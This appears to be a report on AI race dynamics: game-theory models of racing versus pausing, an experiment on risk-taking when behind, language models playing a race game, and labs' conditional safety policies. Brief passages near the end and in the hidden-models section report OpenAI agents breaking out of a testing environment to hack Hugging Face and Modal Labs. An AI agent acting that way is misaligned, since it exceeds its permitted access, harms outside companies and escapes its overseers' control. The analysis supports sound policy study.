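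A lab that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule does. If one of Gan's three labs cuts capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the drop under the common rule. The two rivals slow down because they are already more likely to win, so more speed adds less to their expected payoff. If the prize were smaller, they might speed up in response to a modest slowdown by the first lab.

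Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, when a firm convincingly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. In both models, rivals respond in some way when the prize is large. In practice, it is hard to make the commitment believable, since a lab can move its chips back to capability research in a day.

### When the results fail

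These three models share some assumptions that may not hold for AI labs. They assume that being first brings a prize, that precautions slow firms down, and that firms in effect choose once and stick to their choice. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead watch each other and stop in response, which can change the outcome.

Sweet (2026) reported in *Who'll win AI race?* that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas, while the risk of AI going rogue is shared. If followers soon catch up and earn nearly as much as the leader, firms have much less reason to cut corners on safety. This corresponds to low enmity (e) in Armstrong's model. With two teams and public information, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 reduces the chance of disaster from 52% to under 7%.

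Racing at an expected loss also becomes harder to justify. In the earlier example, the prize is $100 billion and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm $150 billion. If the loser gets 80% as much as the winner when all goes well, withdrawing is better than certain victory if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by just over 4 percentage points. If the loser gets nothing, the cut has to be about 33 points. Tan likewise found that players stop deploying AGI at an expected loss if enough of the prize is shared, or if whoever causes a disaster is liable for it.

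Labs still share a hazard when arriving early brings no reward. In Gan's model, the risk is then still 12%, twice the risk under the common rule. Followers that catch up also build dangerous systems, which Armstrong's model ignores. Emery-Xu and colleagues derived a formula for races in which the loser's precautions count as well. Applying it to the two-team race with no information, with each team's precautions counting equally, raises the chance of disaster from 25% to 62.5%. Each team's precautions now also benefit its rival, so both teams take fewer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models rival states and finds that a state that is behind and only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. By this reasoning, short leads make winning less valuable but put more dangerous systems into use.

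The assumption that precautions slow development is weakest for the kinds of safety that customers want. Suppose faster adoption of safer products makes up for half the ground a team loses by taking precautions. In Armstrong's model, that has the same effect as doubling µ from 1.5 to 3. With two teams and e at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 25% to zero when neither team knows either's capability, from 50% to 15% when each knows only its own, and from 52% to 30% when each knows both. If precautions put a team at no disadvantage, every team takes all of them. Making a chatbot reliable may come close to that case, but research on controlling systems that don't exist yet probably doesn't.

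A lab can also do more safety research without slowing its capability progress if it uses chips that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) modelled a regulator that limits how much service customers may lose. In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk was lower, without delaying any capability advance. Under the same limit on lost service, the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

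If only one lab bore the cost of safety, it would lose sales to its rivals, but a regulator could make every lab bear that cost.

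## Do people take more risks when they fall behind in a race?

The race models assume that each firm works out its best choice and makes it, and experiments can check whether people in a race behave that way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play rival companies competing for "technological supremacy". Before collecting any data, they registered predictions that people would play more safely when the possible setback was more likely, and that a person's taste for gambling would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the title comes from unplanned analyses, which are more likely to turn up patterns by chance.

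### The rules of the race

In each round, both players choose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also pays more in each round. Two Safe players earn 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever is further along at the end gets 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

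A player who wins or ties the race may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it, while a player who loses the race keeps the earnings from each round, however often they chose Unsafe. The chance of a setback is a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe a third of the time has a 20% chance of a setback.

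If both players stick to one choice throughout, a player earns these amounts on average:

| Player's choice, rival's choice | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the two higher maximums, a pair does far better if both play Safe. But against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player earns more by playing Unsafe too, about five times as much with the 60% maximum and slightly more with the 90% maximum. Someone who copies a reckless rival may therefore just be trying to earn more.

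Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe choices. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe wins the race with only a 10% risk of a setback. That player averages about 99 units, compared with 59 for never choosing Unsafe. With a 60% maximum risk, the average is about 103. The temptation to take one small risk is almost the same in both groups, which may be why the difference in maximum risk mattered so little.

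### What went with Unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited their participants online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on. On average, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time when the maximum was 60% or 90%, and 64% of the time when it was 10%. However, the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in how often people chose Unsafe isn't statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling.

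The clearest pattern was that players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han used logistic regression, which estimates how each circumstance changes the odds of an Unsafe choice (the chance that a player makes it, divided by the chance that they don't). For these players, the coefficient on a rival's Unsafe choice was 0.607, which multiplies the odds by e^0.607, or about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would therefore choose it 65% of the time. If rivals' choices had no effect, chance would produce a coefficient this large in only about two of every thousand experiments (p = 0.002).

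The size of this effect is less certain than that suggests. In the analysis the researchers registered in advance, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient was only 0.282 and fell just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.057). That analysis may understate the effect, because two players who copy each other raise or lower their pair's general level together.

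The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In the fullest version of the main analysis, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so players were more likely to choose Unsafe the further behind they were. But this coefficient applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. The table shows the chance of an Unsafe choice after each kind of round, calculated using the other coefficients and assuming a 50% chance for a player who is level with their opponent.

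| Previous round | One step behind | One step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 57% | 43% |
| Player chose Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 45% | 55% |

After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were behind took fewer risks than players who were ahead. In simpler versions of the analysis, which estimate one effect of position for all situations, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play, but the difference is not statistically significant. The paper's results therefore don't fully support its title.

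The results could still mask a tendency to gamble when behind. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many people who choose it often whatever their position. The coefficient after two Safe choices did strengthen, from −0.238 (p = 0.113) to −0.296, when the analysis also controlled for each player's first-round choice, a rough measure of how bold they were to begin with.

People who chose Unsafe in the first round had about a third higher odds of choosing it later than people who didn't (a coefficient of 0.291). In the fullest version of the model, the coefficient fell to 0.217 and was no longer significant by the usual standard. The first choice may reflect a person's habits or influence how the rival plays, and this experiment can't separate the two.

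### Trying harder and gambling more

Older experiments on patent races measure spending, not risk-taking, and in those races being behind often makes people try less. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people raced in pairs to 16 points, paying for 0, 1 or 2 points of progress each round. In the longer races, tied players bought an average of 1.65 points a round, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

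How hard laggards try depends on what they could gain by catching up. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) ran a laboratory experiment to test the theory that competition spurs level rivals to innovate but discourages laggards. Players paid for a chance of moving one step ahead. When the researchers cut level players' profits from half the leader's profit to nothing, level players paid for a chance of success about 10 percentage points higher in long races. Laggards paid for a chance about 6 points lower in long races and 11 points lower in short ones, where they had less time to take the lead after catching up.

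Falling behind doesn't discourage followers in every experiment. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) found that leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, contrary to the theory being tested.

In these patent races, a follower has to pay to go faster and may get nothing back. In the AI race game, going faster hurts a player only if they win and then suffer a setback, so a follower has little to lose by choosing Unsafe. A struggling lab could plausibly cut its research budget and also skip tests.

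Weightlifting competitions offer evidence on risk-taking by professionals with a lot at stake. Lifters must announce each weight before they try it, and a heavier weight brings a better score but a higher chance of failure. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than they would have in first place, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The extra risk shrank further down the ranking and disappeared below 17th place. People seem to take the most risk when they are behind but can still catch up. If firms are similar, a lab just behind the leaders is more of a danger than one with no hope of catching them.

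### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the AI race game, five of them small, cheap versions. Each model took both sides in 30 races, and a separate program kept score. To see what influenced each model's choices, the researchers trained another program to predict its next choice from its own last move, its rival's last move, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number.

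| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
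| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people's average, but it did not react to its rival as people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas the maximum risk hardly affected people's choices.

The models also played much more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the study compared 340 people with repeated runs of a single program.

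When the prompt described the company's executive as very fond of risk instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' taste for gambling had almost no connection with how they played.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily, although several of the theoretical models predict more danger with more firms. The races are a poor test of that prediction because adding companies also changed the payments in each round and lengthened the prompt.

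In these larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead. When the prompt included a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect this is the same sorting problem as with people, since a model that often chooses Unsafe will often be in front.

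It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension thoroughly only in Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model not among the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Its Unsafe rate also ranged from zero to about a third depending on the story told around the game, even though the rules stayed the same. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people in these experiments, and a company that asked one for advice about a race might get an answer that depended on how it worded the question.

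### From players to firms

Every participant in the human experiment had a rival, so the experiment can show which situations within a race went with more or less risk, but not that competition made anyone take more risks. Showing that would require a group of people developing the technology alone.

The risk also fell only on the player who had chosen Unsafe, and only if that player won or tied, so falling behind protected players from it. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that with a 90% maximum, the best reply to a reckless rival is to stay half a step behind and let the rival face the setback. An AI lab can't protect itself from a shared hazard by coming second, so it has one less reason to stay behind. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 might refuse to gamble with other people's lives. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether firms facing a shared hazard would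 be more or less careful.

The stakes were tiny, with a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work. The weightlifting evidence suggests that people still take risks to catch up when a career is at stake, but a failed lift doesn't bankrupt anyone or lead to a lawsuit.

Participants also decided alone and within two minutes, while a lab's decision to skip a test may need approval from engineers, lawyers and a board, and regulators may punish it later. But involving more people doesn't always make a decision more cautious. In 2003 the psychologist Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared individuals with groups in similar dilemmas, and found that the groups usually competed harder. Investors could push a lab toward caution or toward risk, depending on whether they are more afraid of a disaster or of losing the race.

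The Future of Life Institute gave its best safety grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are also among the most capable labs. This roughly fits the idea that firms in front take fewer risks. But leading labs also have more money for safety work and more reputation to lose, so the grades would probably look much the same even if falling behind had no effect on risk-taking.

The experiment supports copying rivals as an explanation for risk-taking more strongly than it supports falling behind, but copying depends on what players can see. Each player learned after every round whether the rival had chosen Safe or Unsafe. A lab sees its rivals' products but usually not the tests they skipped, so it may take risks because it imagines that they are taking them. The same coefficient also means that people were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. This tendency could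 help labs slow down together if they could see one another's precautions.

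## When can rivals slow down together without being forced?

People in the race experiment tended to copy a rival's caution as well as recklessness. When no law requires caution, two rival firms can both remain cautious only if neither gains by abandoning it.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game

Suppose two firms can each race, developing capabilities as fast as possible regardless of safety, or pace, slowing down so that safety work can keep up. If both pace, each earns 6. If both race, each earns 4. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 2.

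Each firm earns 2 more by racing, whether its rival slows down (8 instead of 6) or races (4 instead of 2). So both race and earn 4, although both would earn 6 if they both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by informing on the other but would both get shorter sentences if neither talked.

Now suppose that racing also brings a risk of disaster, which costs each firm 3 on average.

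| Shared loss | Both pace | Both race | One races alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 each | 4 each | 8 for the racer, 2 for the other |
| 3 if anyone races | 6 each | 1 each | 5 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| 3 if one races, 6 if both do | 6 each | −2 each | 5 for the racer, −1 for the other |

If each firm loses 3 whenever either one races, a firm whose rival paces earns 6 by pacing and 5 by racing. If its rival races, it earns 1 by racing and loses 1 by pacing. Both firms pacing and both firms racing are now Nash equilibria. This kind of coordination game, in which each firm wants to do what the other does, is called a stag hunt. A commentary in Fortune (2026) traces the name to a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone.

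If the loss rises to 6 when both firms race, pacing is better even against a racing rival (−1 instead of −2), so both pace. Racing disappears because the second racer adds to the danger. A larger loss that was the same whether one firm raced or both wouldn't eliminate racing.

A bigger shared loss reduces how much the firms need to trust each other. A firm that paces always gives up 2, and it avoids the shared loss only if its rival also paces. If the loss is 3 whenever anyone races, pacing is the better choice once the firm thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pace. If the loss is 10, that threshold falls to 20%.

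### Keeping level with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change how fast they develop AI capabilities at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, as researchers learn to control AI and institutions prepare for it. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the yearly rate of disaster, may rise as the gap between that firm's capability and safety widens.

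Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger, so both firms earn more when both advance equally.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. As a multiple of today's yearly profit, pacing forever is worth

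1 / (r − g(α − β))

and racing forever is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

where r is the discount rate. For illustration, let α be 0.4, β 0.3, g 0.5 and r 15%. Pacing is then worth 10 years of today's profit. Racing is worth about 11 years' profit if the hazard is 4% and less than 7 if it is 10%.

Whether firms actually pace depends on two cutoffs:

| Hazard | In the example | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
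| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting pacing isn't |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 20% | Pacing and racing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 20% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing isn't |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less when both slow down than when it slows down alone. If both slow down, each loses some growth from its own research but is harmed less by its rival's research. A firm that slows down alone loses that growth without the reduction in harm. Between the cutoffs, both firms would therefore prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about by itself. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a short period of safety and loses its lead. The firms can keep each other pacing if each expects the other to respond to any breach by racing forever.

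Firms can also start pacing too late. If capabilities are already ahead of safety, the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up. With a 10% hazard in the example, two evenly matched firms will wait up to about three years and three months, but they will race if safety would take longer to catch up.

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth to keep level with it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the hazard cutoffs fall from 5% and 20% to 2.5% and 10%. A higher hazard also favors pacing. In both cases, racing remains an equilibrium as long as the hazard stays below the upper cutoff.

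Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress as given, so their model doesn't show how much firms will spend on it. But if the labs' own research sets that speed, safety research makes a slowdown easier to keep up, a benefit that the earlier models leave out. Every lab gets this benefit, including those that didn't pay for the research.

### Models that rivals can't see

A firm can secretly break an agreement if it keeps its new models to itself for a while. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay during which a model is invisible to the rival and creates neither profit nor danger. A firm that cheats can race unnoticed during the delay, and by the time its rival responds, the cheating firm has a lead it never has to give up.

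In the example, pacing remains an equilibrium with a delay of up to three years and four months if the hazard is 10%, but only up to about eight months if the hazard is 6%. For comparison, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and is never one if the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

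The assumption that unreleased models create no danger is doubtful, given that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a testing environment. But the advantage of cheating in secret doesn't depend on it alone. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, such as to an outside evaluator.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) examines firms that can't restart once they stop. In this case, the danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop, and they keep earning from what they have already built.

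If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop at the same level. The technology goes no further than that because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too.

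Those limits can still be dangerously high. In one example, improvements in a firm's own technology make its revenue grow at 30% a year, apart from any change in market share. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year. If market shares were fixed, both firms would stop after about a year, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. If customers move to the more capable firm as readily as the example assumes, the race lasts between 1.9 and 3.5 years, and the chance of disaster rises to between 44% and 78%, even with perfect information.

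A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If detection takes long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In another example, this happens when detection takes an average of 15 years, but the danger there is extreme, with a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing. When detection is fast, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they go slightly past the upper limit.

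Distrust does more damage than slow news. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the same extreme danger and an average delay of two years before a firm learns that its rival has stopped, their formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
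| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria |
| 30% | Two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 24% |
| 50% | Two willing firms race forever with a probability of at most 4% |

So little trust is enough only because racing is almost certain to end in disaster soon. If the chance of disaster is 45% a year instead of 63%, no stop is possible unless a firm thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to be willing to stop.

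Faster detection can at first make agreement harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the firms can agree on a date and stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster. Stopping becomes possible again only if detection takes less than seven months.

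This happens because firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together on an agreed date, but then each has to act without proof that the other is doing the same. With faster news, a firm loses little by carrying on until it has proof, but if both firms do that, neither stops. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows. Faster news helps here because a willing rival follows sooner, but it has to be very fast before going first is worth the risk.

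In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) took "trust, but verify" as the paper's lesson and compared the tools a slowdown would need with those of nuclear arms control. Clark also noted the awkward middle range. That range matters because labs that distrust one another may build verification gradually, and the first improvements might only give each lab a reason to wait for the others.

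Some of these results depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. If a powerful AI system stays dangerous after development ends, stopping doesn't remove the hazard, so a hazard that is severe but no longer rising can't end the race. Firms that already live with a high risk also have less to lose by adding to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a pause still helps in this case because it gives safety time to catch up.

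### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think a voluntary slowdown is hopeless often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Ikaxas, disputes this with a simple model of two sides that might build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one builds it safely, that side gains W and the other loses W. If both try, each has an even chance of winning. Whichever side builds it has a probability q of losing control, in which case both sides lose D.

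When its rival holds back, a side that builds gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q. Holding back is better if q is more than

W / (W + D)

The game is a stag hunt if q is above a certain threshold and a prisoner's dilemma if it is below. The threshold is 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Ikaxas was responding partly to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because each side would fear that the other might break out of it. Ikaxas was also responding to a 2026 post in which Hunter Ash pointed out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas safety advocates themselves hold that building a superintelligence is the same as firing it. If a rival secretly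 builds one that works, there is no way to retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

The formula answers the claim about 50%, but not the fear that a rival is building in secret. In Ikaxas's model, a side that expects its rival to build always does better by building too, however bad doom would be. The essay therefore shows that a mutual pause can be stable once each side believes the other will pause, but not how they would come to believe it. Ikaxas likewise calls verification and assurance the hard part.

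One commenter on the essay objected that the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of doom. For a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, building it quickly could mean living indefinitely instead of dying. If doom is only half as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 67%. Ikaxas replied that few government leaders think about life extension, but conceded that the heads of AI labs might.

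Tan found that a shared catastrophe doesn't deter a player whose rival will race anyway, which is a more general reason for pessimism. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND. By Tan's account, they found that restraint becomes stable when the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because Abraham and colleagues consider players who haven't started racing, while Tan considers players who already have.

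The example at the start of this section allows both results because, with a loss of 3 whenever anyone races, each firm should match its rival's choice to pace or race. The disagreement is about what each lab should expect of the others, and as of late 2026 the labs are racing.

Other analysts frame the choice differently. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Companies have fewer legal ways to sabotage a rival than countries do. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish player, no matter how fast everyone else is going. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace asks what stops a handful of people from coordinating when they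 themselves say that AI is a huge and imminent risk.

Some of the dispute may be about words. In a reply to Ikaxas's *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point*, a reader suggested that people who say "prisoner's dilemma" might only mean that the right choice depends on what others do. But in a real prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each firm whatever the others do. People who use the term in the looser sense are describing a coordination game.

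Executives' public statements don't settle whether they are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed. A player in a coordination game would say this, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma also has a reason to say it, since it gains if the others believe it and stop.

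### What impatient owners change

A higher discount rate makes racing more likely when the danger grows over time. The extra profit from racing comes early and the worst of the danger comes later, so impatient owners give more weight to the profit. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, patience does not affect the cutoffs if the hazard is the same however far capabilities are ahead of safety.

Suppose instead that the hazard in the earlier example starts at zero and climbs steadily while the firms race. At a discount rate of 15%, pacing becomes an equilibrium if the hazard climbs by at least 0.7 percentage points a year. At 25%, the hazard has to climb by at least 1.2 points a year. Constant racing also remains an equilibrium if the hazard climbs by no more than about 7 points a year at the lower discount rate, or almost 10 at the higher one.

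In *Racing to Ruin*, impatience also raises the trust firms need, because a firm that stops gives up ground now for safer profits later. Doubling the discount rate from 10% to 20% raises the boundaries in the trust table from 9% and 17% to 15% and 33%. It also halves the detection delay at which racing forever becomes an equilibrium, from 15 years to seven and a half.

In Tan's model, by contrast, patience doesn't help. If a lab is sure that its rivals will race whatever it does, replacing its owners with more patient ones won't slow it down.

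How bad a disaster looks to a firm also depends on who owns it. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose winning would make a lab ten times as valuable, so its shareholders could gain nine times what they could lose. By Ikaxas's formula, a firm that cared only about its share price would join a mutual pause only if the chance of disaster were above 90%. For an investor with 1% of their wealth in the lab, a disaster that also destroyed everything else they owned would be 100 times as bad as losing the shares alone, and the threshold would fall to about 8%. Investors with broad holdings therefore have more financial reason than a lab's founders to want a slowdown, though they can act on it only if they have some say in what the lab does.

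### More firms, unequal firms and disagreement

The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more than two firms, if each sees at once when another stops. But a firm with more rivals may need more trust in each of them. In the example with a loss of 3, suppose that one racing firm is enough to cause the loss. A firm with one rival must think that rival is at least two-thirds likely to pace. With four rivals, the chance that all of them pace must be at least two-thirds, so if they decide independently, each must be just over 90% likely to pace.

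Not every firm has to slow down immediately, though. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only the most capable firm creates danger, so a firm that is behind can race without adding danger until it catches up. If safety isn't too far behind, the leader slows down or pauses, the follower races until they are level, and then both pace. The leader has to give up its whole lead, which would be hard to explain to shareholders who bought shares in a company that was ahead.

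The laggard may not slow down after catching up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that either pause or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one outcome, called subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway. The laggard races because it is less afraid of the consequences and sees a chance to overtake. When the two are nearly level, both usually race.

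Roussel and colleagues also found that a pause is easier to sustain when winning matters less, or when the states are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. They argue that rising concern about AI is making a moratorium more plausible, but growing concern among the public or researchers doesn't necessarily change what governments or firms believe. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

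Disagreement about the risk can undo a slowdown even if most labs want one. Suppose two executives both think doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the risk at 15% and the other at 2%. By Ikaxas's formula, the worried one would pace if the other did. But the sceptic would race regardless, so the worried one would race too. If a second lab racing added enough danger, as in the last row of the first table, the worried lab would pace alone and the sceptic would take the lead. Safety research would therefore do more for a slowdown by convincing the sceptic than by worrying the other executive further.

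## What has happened when AI firms tried to hold back?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy on when it would hold back a dangerous model, and both policies depend partly on what rivals do. In 2026, leaders of both companies called for a joint slowdown, which raised the question of whether competition law would let them agree on one.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous models. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is presumably that strict safeguards at OpenAI protect the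 public less once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed that commitment. It will now delay a potentially catastrophic model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors carried on.

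Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that the labs had created this problem themselves. He told Axios that they had spent years stalling regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

A conditional promise can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms hold back because each expects the other to race if either one cheats, and OpenAI's clause gives rivals a milder version of that warning. But the warning works only on a rival that wants OpenAI to be careful. A lab that doesn't care about safety loses nothing when OpenAI lowers its standards, and that lab could end up setting the standard for everyone.

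Anthropic's condition fits the theory less well. In the same model, a leader slows down until its follower catches up, and then both pace. Anthropic's promise instead lapses at about the time a rival catches up, which is when the race models predict the most corner-cutting. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it still has a significant lead, so an outsider would find it hard to show that it had broken the promise.

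Kaplan's argument also goes too far if the race models are right. In the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down somewhat when one lab does, but one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

A dispute with the Pentagon that same winter gave Kaplan some support. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but Amodei called its messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater" in a leaked memo quoted by Goldman. Anthropic's refusal lost it the customer and did not keep AI out of classified networks, but its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. Consumers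 may therefore reward a refusal that makes the news, though they are less likely to notice when a lab quietly delays a training run.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei backed a pause that every competitor would join, but neither committed his company to anything. Amodei said that if the US stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and that he was confident they could work it out.

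On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI therefore stopped some work alone while competing hard, but it did so after an accident, without an agreement that others could join.

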